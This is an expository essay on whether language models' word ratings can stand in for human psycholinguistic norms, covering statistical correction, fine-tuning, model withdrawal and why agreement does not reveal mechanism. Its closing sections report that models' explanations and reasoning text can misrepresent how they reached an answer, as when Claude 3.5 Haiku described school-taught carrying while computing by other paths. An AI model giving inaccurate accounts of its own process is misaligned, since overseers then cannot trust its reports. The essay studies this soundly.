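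Suppose people rate the concreteness of 100 words, and a model rates those words and 10,000 others (the numbers are invented). The model's average for the 10,000 words is 3.1. On the 100 words, its ratings are 0.3 higher than people's on average, so the corrected estimate of people's average for the 10,000 words is 2.8.

The human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the model ratings 1.1 and the differences 0.7. With the human ratings alone, the standard error of the mean would be 1.2/√100 = 0.12. With the model ratings as well, it is

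√(0.7²/100 + 1.1²/10,000) = √(0.0049 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval shrinks from about ±0.24 to ±0.14. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to rate about 287 words instead of 100. The interval shrinks because the model's errors vary less than the ratings do, so 100 words are enough to estimate the average error fairly well. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from those 100 words, so having the model rate another 100,000 would hardly reduce it.

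The standard deviations in this example imply a correlation of about 0.82 between model and human ratings. If the correlation were 0.4 and the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings stayed the same, the standard error would be 0.127. That is larger than the 0.12 from human ratings alone, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this weakness by weighting the model's ratings according to how well they predict human ratings. A weight of 0 leaves only the human average, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With a correlation of 0.4, the best weight is about 0.43 and the standard error falls to 0.11, a small improvement on 0.12.

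The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, so researchers can use it with a closed one. In its basic form, though, it assumes that both sets of words are independent random draws from the same population. Brysbaert's norms cover words that most people know, so researchers can't use 100 words from that list to correct a model's ratings of rare technical terms.

The model also has to be independent of the data. If a closed model has memorised the human ratings of the 100 words, its errors on them will be unusually small, and the correction will be too small for the other 10,000. The same can happen if a researcher uses the 100 words to choose the prompt. Newly collected ratings can't have been memorised, but they may not be independent of each other. If the same 25 people rate all 100 words and tend to give high numbers, every rating will be a little too high, and the confidence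 interval won't reflect this.

The correction applies to the mean and doesn't repair individual ratings. If the model rates *atom* a point too high and *lemon* a point too low, subtracting 0.3 from both leaves *lemon* further off. So the method suits the third purpose in the table but does little for someone choosing stimuli. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to regression coefficients, so researchers testing theories can use it instead of simply replacing human ratings with model ratings. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies prediction-powered inference to language models' answers to survey questions.

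*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that researchers use a model's estimates only after calibrating them on human data and confirming them with an equivalence test. For this test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then show that the actual difference is smaller. This standard is harder to meet than finding no significant difference, which can happen simply because a study used too few words.

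### Whose ratings the model reproduces

Each of these methods compares the model with some group of people, and a good proxy for one group may not be a good one for another. In the Singapore study, naming the dialect in the prompt raised the correlation between the students' valence ratings and GPT-4o's most likely answers from 0.40 to 0.76.

The prompt may only have helped GPT-4o to recognise words such as *makan* (eating or food), not to take the point of view of Singaporeans. To find out whether a model captures a community's attitudes, researchers would need words that mean the same everywhere but that people in Singapore rate differently. Such words probably exist. Siew's earlier work found that humour ratings from North America, Britain and Singapore were highly correlated, but that people rated a word as less funny if it was common in their own dialect.

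Even when the prompt named the dialect, GPT-4o's ratings were distributed differently from the students'. Its average arousal rating was 4.36 on a nine-point scale, compared with the students' 5.42, and its valence ratings were more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.55 against 1.04). A researcher could use GPT-4o's ratings to rank words roughly, but not to measure how arousing Singapore English words are overall.

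The human norms don't represent all Singaporeans either. The raters were students with an average age of about 21, and 89% of those whose ethnicity was known were Chinese, compared with about 75% of the population. If the other 11% rated a word three points lower than the Chinese raters did, the norm would be only a third of a point below the Chinese raters' average. A model could then match the norm closely even if its rating was far from the minority's.

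Trott cites a case in which model judgments matched one group's better than another's. Dillion and colleagues found that a model's moral judgments correlated well with those of English-speaking participants, but Ramezani and Xu found weaker agreement with judgments from around the world. A high correlation with English speakers would be a poor reason to use the model as a proxy for people in general.

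Differences between individuals are harder still to recover from a norm-like rating, which is a single number per word. Models can reproduce some of these differences if they have information about the individuals. As Hullman and colleagues recount, Park and colleagues gave a model in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people and had it predict each person's answers to a large social survey. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. But this method requires interviewing people first, and a prompt that asks for the valence of *makan* includes no such information about individuals.

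### Fine-tuning on human ratings

Another way to bring a model's ratings closer to those of a particular group is to fine-tune it on that group's ratings. Training on words paired with their human ratings adjusts the model's weights so that its answers move towards those ratings. Companies such as OpenAI offer fine-tuning for some closed models without giving customers access to the weights.

Conde and colleagues took 2,545 words with familiarity ratings in both the Glasgow norms and the older MRC database. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,500 and tested it on the remaining 1,045. Its rank correlation with human ratings rose from about 0.8 to about 0.9, higher than the correlation between the two human databases.

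The gain from training depended on which ratings were used. Training on the Glasgow ratings raised the correlation with the Glasgow norms by 0.10, whereas training on the MRC ratings raised it by only 0.03. The correlation with the MRC norms rose by 0.09 after training on the MRC ratings and by 0.04 after training on the Glasgow ratings. Much of what the model learned therefore applied to only one set of norms, perhaps because the two groups of raters knew somewhat different words. Training on the average of the two sets of ratings gave nearly the full gain on both.

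Sendín, Reviriego Vasallo, Haro Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Combining the power of large language models with finetuning*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to estimate the age of acquisition of Spanish words. Its estimates agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other, at about 0.85. However, as Conde and colleagues describe, the raters who supplied the training data had put every word learned after the age of 11 into a single category, so the fine-tuned model gave all late-learned words an age of 10 or 11.

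English age estimates showed a milder version of this. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with the 2012 norms from 0.82 to 0.89, but it also lowered the highest estimate from 25.5 to 15, below the norms' maximum of about 18. Agreement with Green's new ratings for reading improved by only 0.02. So fine-tuning can make a model a better proxy for the kind of rating it was trained on while barely improving it as a proxy for a closely related rating.

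In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) report the largest improvement. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words, then had it rate 1,572 other words on all eleven scales. They calculated the distance between each pair of these words in the model's ratings and in people's. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.72 after. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less.

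Wu and colleagues describe this as a reorganisation of the model's "internal representations", and one of their figure captions refers to embeddings. In their methods section, however, a word's representation is the list of eleven numbers that the model gave when prompted. They used GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, so they had no activations to examine. They showed that the ratings changed. Fine-tuning may have changed what the model encodes about the senses, or taught the model how to express on this scale what it already encoded.

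Some of the results fit the second explanation. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although GPT-4's had reached 0.66 on Trott and Bergen's sentences. GPT-4o-mini probably had some information about which things people can see, but the prompt contained no example words, and the model may have used the scale in an unsuitable way. The poor transfer from multiple-choice questions to ratings also makes sense if much of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from learning the rating task.

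Someone who needs sensory ratings for more words can use the model's ratings whichever explanation is right. But the fine-tuned ratings can't show how much a model can learn about the senses from text, because the model was fine-tuned on ratings from people who can see and smell.

### The case against replacing raters

Some objections apply even when model and human ratings agree very closely. Conde and colleagues ask whether a language model is the right kind of system to provide the ratings. If a model was never trained on smells or tastes, one might reject its smell rating for *garlic* however well it matches the human one. Trott calls this a question of face validity and notes that it is hard to agree on criteria for it. The results for pitch and colour show that people's judgments about what a text-trained model could know have not been reliable.

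A more practical objection is that researchers have most reason to substitute model ratings where nobody can check them. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to use models for studying groups that are hard to reach, questionnaires that are too long for people, and past attitudes. Good agreement between model and human ratings of familiar English words is weak evidence that models would be accurate in any of these cases. Trott also worries that if researchers stop collecting human ratings, their datasets may drift towards the models' biases, and so will theories built on them. Later models might then learn from those datasets and agree closely with them despite the bias.

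The usual reply is that a proxy doesn't have to share a mechanism with the thing it predicts. For example, psychologists use counts of how often words appear in subtitles to predict how quickly people recognise them, although people don't recognise words by counting them. Similarly, a model's concreteness ratings can help a researcher choose stimuli even if the model produces them in a completely different way from people. This seems right for the first three purposes, provided that the researcher has checked the model on a fair sample of the relevant words.

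The reply is weaker when the theory is about the judgments themselves. If a psychologist wants to know whether people rely on vision when they judge concreteness, the ratings matter because people made them. A model's ratings could suggest what to look for, but they couldn't show how people make those judgments.

Conde and colleagues recommend that researchers use model ratings only to augment human data and not rely on them for stimuli that no one has rated. Taken literally, this would rule out filling gaps, which is a main reason to want model ratings. Yet in the same guide, they explain how to extend a validated procedure to as many as 150,000 English words. A more workable rule would allow model ratings for unrated words if people have rated a random sample of the same kind of word.

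Trott suggests another form of augmentation, in which researchers collect five human ratings per word instead of ten and combine them with the model's. This could save considerable money, since his GPT-4 ratings cost about $320 for some 32,000 judgments, roughly the cost of one human judgment per item at the US federal minimum wage.

### When the model changes or disappears

Validation of a closed model applies only to the version tested, which may later become unavailable. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, for instance, after Conde and colleagues had tested it. A newer or more expensive model isn't necessarily a better replacement. In their tests, GPT-4.5 produced worse ratings than GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

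A closed model can become unavailable in the middle of a study. Green and colleagues had already collected their untuned age estimates from GPT-4o when their university retired the model, so they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 instead. They expected the two models' untuned estimates to correlate at 0.99 but didn't test this, partly to avoid the environmental impact. The rise from 0.82 to 0.89 may therefore be partly due to the change of model.

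Conde and colleagues advise recording the exact model version, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, along with the prompt and settings, and keeping a dated copy of every validated set of ratings. They also say that researchers should check every new run against human data before trusting it, even if the same program worked well before. Researchers who fine-tune a model still depend on the company, because the tuned model stays on its servers.

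How much a model's withdrawal matters again depends on the purpose. A saved table of GPT-4o's concreteness ratings remains as useful for choosing stimuli as when it was last checked, just as Brysbaert's norms remain useful although nobody could reassemble the raters. But a researcher who needs ratings for 500 more words has to get them from a different model, which may give higher or lower ratings. Having the new model also rate several hundred of the old words would reveal such a shift, but the researcher would need human ratings for at least a sample of the 500 new words to tell which model is closer to people on them.

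An open-weight model avoids much of this, since researchers can archive the weights and run the same version years later. Conde and colleagues recommend using one whenever its agreement with human norms is good enough, and fine-tuning can improve that agreement. In their familiarity study, fine-tuning brought the small Llama 3.1-8B almost level with GPT-4o-mini.

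## Why agreement does not identify the mechanism

A psychologist can choose stimuli from a table of GPT-4o's ratings without knowing how the model produced them. Someone who concludes from the same table that GPT-4o judges concreteness as people do is claiming much more. The argument against this step is short:

1. A claim about a mechanism concerns the internal steps and stored information that cause a model's ratings.
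2. Several different internal processes can yield the same ratings.
3. A study that observes only ratings can't tell apart processes that yield the same ratings.
4. So agreement with human norms doesn't show which process produced a model's ratings, or that people use the same one.

Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits several incompatible explanations.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Someone might reply that a model "understands" concreteness if it rates words sensibly in enough situations, whatever goes on inside it. Ratings can support that claim, but the claim doesn't describe a mechanism.

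Premise 2 has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker one, two processes yield the same ratings only for the words and prompts that a study happened to use, so a better study with new prompts would distinguish them. On the stronger one, they yield the same outputs for every possible prompt, so no study of outputs could distinguish them and only access to the model's internals would help. Premise 3 holds on either reading.

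### Five ways to rate a word's concreteness

Suppose a model receives the prompt that Martínez and colleagues used, with *blackbird* among the examples of a 5 and *hope* among the examples of a 1. It could arrive at a rating in at least five ways:

- Stored norms: it recalls the word's published mean, exactly or roughly.
- Comparison with anchors: it estimates whether the word has more in common with *blackbird* or with *hope*.
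- An internal direction: it computes one number from the word's activations and converts that number into a rating.
- Surface cues: it gives low ratings to words with endings such as *-ness* and high ratings to other words.
- Rater prediction: it estimates what a typical person in a norming study would answer, mistakes included.

The activations at one layer of a network form a list of several thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers. If concrete words lie further along some direction than abstract ones, the corresponding sum ranks words by concreteness.

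Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found a direction for concreteness in four open-weight models by subtracting the average activations for abstract nouns from those for concrete nouns. They then shifted activations along this direction while the models rewrote figurative sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the number of literal rewrites from 42 to 71 out of 100. The result makes an internal direction a serious candidate for the mechanism behind concreteness ratings, but the experiment measured its effect on rewritten sentences, not on ratings. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may carry other properties that tend to go with concreteness.

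For some words, all five processes would give nearly the same ratings (these figures are invented):

| Process | *bicycle* | *lemon* | *fairness* | *usefulness* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored norms | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison with anchors | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal direction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Surface cues | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater prediction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Any two rows correlate at 0.98 or more. With other words or prompts, some of the processes would come apart:

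| Pair | New prompt | Could it separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface cues and any other process | Rate *harness* and *truth* | Yes |
| Exactly stored norms and any other process | Rate words that have no norms | Yes |
| Comparison with anchors and an internal direction | Change the example words | Sometimes |
| Roughly stored norms and an internal direction | Rate words that have no norms | No |
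| Rater prediction and an internal direction | Ask what typical raters would say | No |

*Harness* ends in *-ness* but names a physical object, so a model that relied on word endings would rate its concreteness far too low. It would also rate the concreteness of *truth* far too high.

Changing the example words is a less certain test. If the model judges how much a word resembles *blackbird*, replacing *blackbird* with a tool should lower the rating of *sparrow* relative to that of *hammer*. If the model reads ratings from a direction and uses the examples only to set the ends of the scale, all the ratings may shift, but their order should stay much the same. However, the model might combine both processes by comparing each word with the examples along the direction, and then the order wouldn't change either.

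In the last two rows, both descriptions can be true of the same rating. Training on Brysbaert's table might have created or sharpened a concreteness direction, which the model then applies to words outside the table. Similarly, a model that predicts how typical raters would respond may do so by reading a direction that tracks their ratings. Brysbaert's raters placed *deafening* near the abstract end despite their instructions. If a model gave the word a low rating under the ordinary prompt and a high one when told to apply the definition strictly, it would seem to be following the raters by default, but it would still be unclear how it did so.

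### Two models that agree with people but not with each other

So far the five processes have given almost identical ratings. Real studies report looser agreement, often around 0.8, and this leaves even the ratings themselves quite open. If models A and B correlate with the norms at r(A) and r(B), the lowest possible correlation between the two models is

r(A) × r(B) − √[(1 − r(A)²) × (1 − r(B)²)]

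With both correlations at 0.8, this is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

To see why, put the norms and both sets of ratings on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model's ratings then consist of a part that follows the norms and a remainder that is unrelated to them:

rating = 0.8 × norm + 0.6 × remainder

The correlation between the models is 0.64 plus 0.36 times the correlation between their remainders. The models therefore correlate at 0.64 if the remainders are unrelated and at 0.28 if they are exact opposites. The remainders could be opposites if one model overrated common words and the other underrated them by the same amount, assuming that a word's frequency is unrelated to its norm.

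Part of each remainder comes only from noise in the norms. With the noise ceiling of 0.96 from the earlier invented example, a correlation of 0.8 with the norms implies a correlation of about 0.83 with the whole population's averages. The lowest possible correlation between the models then rises to 0.39. If we ignore noise and both models correlate with the norms at 0.9, the lowest possible correlation is 0.62.

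Agreement between real models is probably well above these limits because the models learn from similar text and share some errors. But Kriegmair and Wulff found that models differ consistently in how they rate particular words, so one can't assume that two models will agree closely. Even a correlation of 1 between them would not show that they use the same process.

### Identical outputs, different internals

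Some internal differences are trivial. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) describes two ways to alter a network's weights without altering its outputs. One is to swap two hidden units together with their connections. The other works for units that apply the function tanh, and consists in reversing the sign of every weight into a unit and every weight out of it. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the two reversals cancel:

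2 × tanh(3x) = −2 × tanh(−3x)

The altered network does the same calculation with its parts relabelled, so it would not count as a rival account of how a model rates words.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, proved that for tanh and similar activation functions, feed-forward networks that compute the same function differ only by symmetries like this sign reversal. A complete record of such a network's outputs would therefore reveal its internals up to relabelling, so premise 2 fails here in its stronger sense. But the proof assumes the exact output for every possible input, and a researcher has only rounded answers to a few thousand prompts. Language models are also more complicated than these networks.

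*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the difference is much more than relabelling. Its networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's entire behaviour. One network, produced by an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another by the usual method until it drew the same skull. Individual units in the evolved network captured regularities of the whole picture, whereas the trained network split the same information among many units and mixed it with unrelated information. Small changes to the weights produced meaningful variations of the skull much more readily in the evolved network. The networks are tiny, and the proof about tanh doesn't cover them because they mix several kinds of unit.

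Language models can also learn different *algorithms* for the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of three or five objects after a series of reshufflings. Someone doing this with cards would probably apply the reshufflings one at a time, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models did. Instead, each model learned one of two methods:

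- The associative method combines neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each further layer doubles the number of reshufflings covered.
- The parity method first works out whether the whole series amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the right one among the rest in a similar way to the associative method.

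Some models learned one method and some the other, even when their training runs differed only in the order of the examples. Li and colleagues identified the methods by examining and replacing activations. They caution that a model using either method must show the patterns they looked for, but that finding those patterns does not prove the model uses that method.

The models did differ in behaviour on long series. Both kinds were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on. Beyond it, models using the parity method still got odd and even right for a while after they had started to get the order wrong, whereas the other models failed at both together. Li and colleagues then used this difference to identify the method in further models from their outputs alone, but they could do so only because they had already looked inside some models and knew which errors each method produced.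 Nobody has yet established which errors go with which method for concreteness ratings.

Examining a network's internals doesn't automatically identify the mechanism either. Researchers often compare networks with decoding measures, which capture what one can read out from all the units together. For example, representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether inputs that are far apart in one network's activations are also far apart in the other's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison.

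Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units in some of them into groups that each specialised in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The specialised networks were as similar to ordinary networks as ordinary networks were to each other (CKA was 0.976 in both cases), and the RSA scores didn't differ significantly either. But a measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%), so a new test again revealed a small difference in behaviour. Bertram and colleagues produced the difference in organisation on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself. They also don't claim to have found two different algorithms.

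The opposite error is also possible, because a network's internals can look very different when little of substance has changed. Suppose one network adds two numbers directly, while another multiplies the second number by 100 and later gives it a weight of 0.01 in the sum. Their outputs are identical, but inputs that differ only in the second number lie a hundred times further apart inside the second network. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed mathematically that, in simple linear networks, neither matching outputs nor similar internals guarantees the other.

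### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. A child and a pocket calculator both get 62 when they add 27 and 35. They match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, because the child carries a one and the calculator works with binary digits.

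Agreement with norms is evidence that, for the words tested, the model maps words to roughly the numbers people give. This is evidence at Marr's computational level, whereas the two ways of tracking reshuffled objects differ at the algorithmic level. Marr's distinction also explains why no prompt could separate rater prediction from an internal direction, since rater prediction describes what the model computes and an internal direction is part of how the model computes it.

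Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, apply the same distinction to models of the brain. They argue that a model should match behaviour and that its activations should also resemble brain recordings, because many internal processes can produce the same behaviour. A model passes their proposed test if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from each other.

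### Linking hypotheses

Comparing a model with people also requires an assumption about which model quantity corresponds to which human measure. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a linking hypothesis and describe four common ones in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*.

| Linking hypothesis | Quantity in the model | Measure in people |
| --- | --- | --- |
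| Similarity | distances between items in the model's internal space | judgments of similarity or typicality, response times |
| Surprisal | how improbable the model finds a word in its context | reading and response times |
| Prompting | answers to the instructions that people received | people's answers |
| Process traces | length or structure of the text a model writes before answering | response times, mental effort |

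Prompted ratings and distances in a model's internal space can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For instance, a model might give *lemon* and *lime* similar concreteness ratings yet represent them far apart in its internal space. Shah and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a property of a model under a particular linking hypothesis, an assumption about which measure of the model corresponds to human judgments.

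Studies of elicited ratings rely on prompting, which is often the only option with a closed model. Prompting has the advantage of comparing ratings directly with ratings. But because it compares only outputs, it cannot by itself show how they were produced. Shah and colleagues add that it shifts the risk of error to the elicitation procedure, since answers may reflect the model's habits of following instructions.

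Process traces, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, may not solve this problem. Shah and colleagues warn that this text can misrepresent what led to the answer, and that the answer may have been fixed before the text was written. If a model writes more before it rates *atom* than before it rates *bicycle*, *atom* may be harder for it, as it might be for a person, but the difference in length may not be enough to show this.

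They recommend treating a good match as the start of an investigation. A match in a single model proves at most that one is possible. Researchers learn more by comparing models that differ in training or design, or by disabling part of a model and checking whether the match disappears. With closed models, researchers can make rough comparisons but can't disable parts of the model.

### Two meanings of "representation"

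Some studies appear to go beyond ratings because they report on a model's "representations". In this literature, the word can mean either activations inside the network or a profile of ratings, such as the eleven sensory and action scores that a model gives *lemon*. Wu and colleagues used it to mean a profile of ratings in their fine-tuning study.

A profile can show patterns that a single scale misses, but it still consists of answers to prompts, so premise 3 applies to it too. The profile may also depend on the task. A model that gives *lemon* a human-like profile on rating scales may list quite different properties when asked to describe a lemon.

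The same ambiguity arises with people. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia and Choksi (2025) inferred an "implicit representational space" from people's behaviour, specifically their judgments about nouns, and compared it with the semantic representations of language models. The two matched significantly, largely because both separated concrete from abstract nouns. Other word properties that matter in psychology did not drive the match. A significant match between two spaces may therefore rest on one dimension they share.

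### Can varied tests narrow the candidates?

An obvious reply is that researchers can collect more than one set of ratings. Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s over whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as descriptions. Anderson used a theorem to argue that behavioural data couldn't decide between such theories, because each could match the other's predictions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support this conclusion. Among other things, Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption that one can always translate the states of one theory into those of the other and back.

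For language models, the reply is right about the milder sense of premise 2. An afternoon's test with the words *harness* and *truth* could rule out surface cues. Kello and colleagues ruled out a fixed lookup by regrouping their word lists. Shah and colleagues likewise consider a claim of alignment stronger when it covers many related effects, especially those that rival theories predict differently.

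How well agreement can identify a mechanism depends partly on how freely researchers may adjust each candidate to fit the data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by fitting each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then had one fitted model generate artificial judgments, refitted all 20 to these, and checked which predicted further artificial judgments best. With 4.2 million judgments to learn from, the model that had generated them predicted best in less than 80% of simulations.

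Guessing would succeed only 5% of the time, so behaviour does carry information about what produced it. But the conditions were favourable, because the true source was always among the candidates and the researchers had millions of judgments. The fitting step caused much of the confusion between candidates, because it reshaped every model's internal geometry to suit the data. Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but predicted people's judgments less well.

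In studies of word ratings, choosing a prompt because its ratings match human norms, or fine-tuning a model on human ratings, makes the model a better proxy for those norms. But it also makes different models' ratings more alike, which leaves less evidence about how each model produced its ratings before these adjustments.

Varied tests can therefore rule out many of the candidate mechanisms. They can't show that the list of candidates was complete, or distinguish between candidates that differ only in steps that never affect an output.

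### Do capable models end up with similar internals?

One could also reply that different mechanisms are possible in principle but probably do not occur in practice. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this is true, one could examine an open-weight model and assume that a closed model of similar ability works in much the same way.

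Part of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis depends on how researchers measured similarity between networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that common similarity scores rise with network size even for unrelated networks. Scores such as CKA rise when networks have more units relative to the number of inputs. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling one network's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's.

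After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' sets of close neighbours still agreed, but the distances between neighbours did not. Chance has much less effect on agreement between neighbour sets. For two unrelated networks, the expected share of common neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours considered and n the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

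Researchers still don't agree on what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that measures of neighbours and measures of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting results to different criteria for alignment.

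Two language models that agree that *lemon* is close to *lime* could still turn this information into ratings in different ways, one by comparing with the anchors and the other by predicting raters' answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a similar contrast for reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. Averaged over pairs of 14 models, similarity (CKA) was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models take in problems similarly but reason about them differently. But untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, so the high score for the early layers may have little to do with what the models learned.

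Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make a stronger case for convergence. The idea is that a hard task has few good solutions, so two networks that solve it must resemble each other. Their theorems concern networks with little spare capacity. If the activations of two such networks match up to a linear transformation in two adjacent layers, many individual units must match as well. The matching share is at least

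units that the task requires in the layer / units in the layer

If a task required 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the layer's units would have a counterpart in the other network. Other theorems give conditions under which a linear match at the last layer implies one at every earlier layer. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, Yamins and Nayebi prove versions of these results that apply only to some components.

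It is unknown whether large language models satisfy the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi think these models may use a moderate or high share of their units, since larger models keep getting better at prediction, but nobody has measured that share. The models that tracked reshuffled objects learned two methods for one task, perhaps because a network with 160 million parameters had more capacity than the task needed. Braun and colleagues offer some support for convergence in their simpler networks, where robustness to small random changes in the weights leaves much less freedom in the internal representation.

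Even if the theorems do apply, the relevant task would be predicting text, so a correlation of 0.8 on concreteness ratings doesn't count as two networks solving the same hard task. Two models that predicted text equally well might share most of their internals and still differ in how they answer rating questions, which also depends on instruction tuning.

Convergence between models also wouldn't show that they work like people. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they face similar constraints, such as those set by their senses, goals and experience. By this reasoning, an open-weight and a closed language model should resemble each other more than either resembles a person with sensory experience of the things words describe. The convergence objection therefore makes evidence from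 open-weight models more relevant to closed ones, but it gives little support to the claim that a model rates words by the same process as people.

### Human raters are opaque too

Nobody knows in detail how Brysbaert's raters arrived at their numbers either. Some may have pictured what each word refers to, others may have thought about how they would explain it, and tired ones may have gone by its ending, so two people who give *atom* a 3 needn't have reached it in the same way. If not knowing the process doesn't disqualify human ratings, one might ask why it should matter for a model's.

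This objection largely succeeds when ratings are used as data, because a proxy needs validation, not a known mechanism. But it doesn't support claims about mechanism. Claiming that a model rates concreteness as people do requires knowing something about both processes, so the claim is harder to establish if the human process is also unknown. There may not even be a single human process to match.

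People have similar bodies and brains and learn words in broadly similar ways, so there is some reason to expect them to produce ratings by a similar process. Psychologists can also draw on response times, brain recordings and studies of patients with brain damage. A language model has a different history and structure, so matching answers alone are weaker evidence that it produces ratings as people do. Its activations are in principle far easier to record and change than brain activity, but outsiders can do neither with a closed model.

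## What a model's own explanation of its ratings shows

After a closed model has rated the concreteness of *hope* as 1, a researcher can prompt it for an explanation. The reply might be that hope is a feeling, which nobody can see or touch. This seems to explain how the model produced the rating, and it takes only one more request.

A model's explanation of its rating could come about in several ways. The process that produced the rating may also have produced the explanation. Or the model may have written what people usually write about abstract words, which it could have learned from dictionaries and psychology papers. In a reasoning model, the explanation may come before the rating and may or may not have guided it.

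If the model had recalled a published norm for *hope*, an explanation caused by the rating process would mention that norm. An explanation learned from human texts would still be about seeing and touching, and it would probably sound more convincing.

### Conditions for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for treating a model's description of its internal state as introspection:

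- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence doesn't run through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it, instead of just turning the state into words.

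A model's description of itself can be accurate without being grounded. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to. Explanations given after a rating can easily fail on internality, because the rating is already in the conversation and the model can work out what would justify it.

A researcher could test for this by replacing the model's rating with one it didn't give, say 5 for *hope*, and asking for the reasons. If the model defended the 5 just as fluently, its explanations would seem to depend on the written number. Lindsey tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.1, inserting the unrelated word *bread* as the model's answer. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added activations representing *bread* while the model processed the earlier text, it accepted the word as intended. Its judgment therefore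 depended on its activations as well as the written conversation.

People don't reliably meet these conditions either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 1970s experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process that used it. Similarly, a model could be right that hope being a feeling affected its rating, yet have no information about how that led to a 1.

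### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input, and followed how these contributed to the answer. One path estimated the sum at about 92. A parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and the two paths together gave 95.

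When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how the model computed the answer in this conversation and found the same parallel paths, so it hadn't switched to the school method.

The mismatch can't be detected from the conversation alone, because the answer is right and the school method would also have produced it. The researchers could find the mismatch only because they had a second source of information about the calculation. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do the calculation in a different way.

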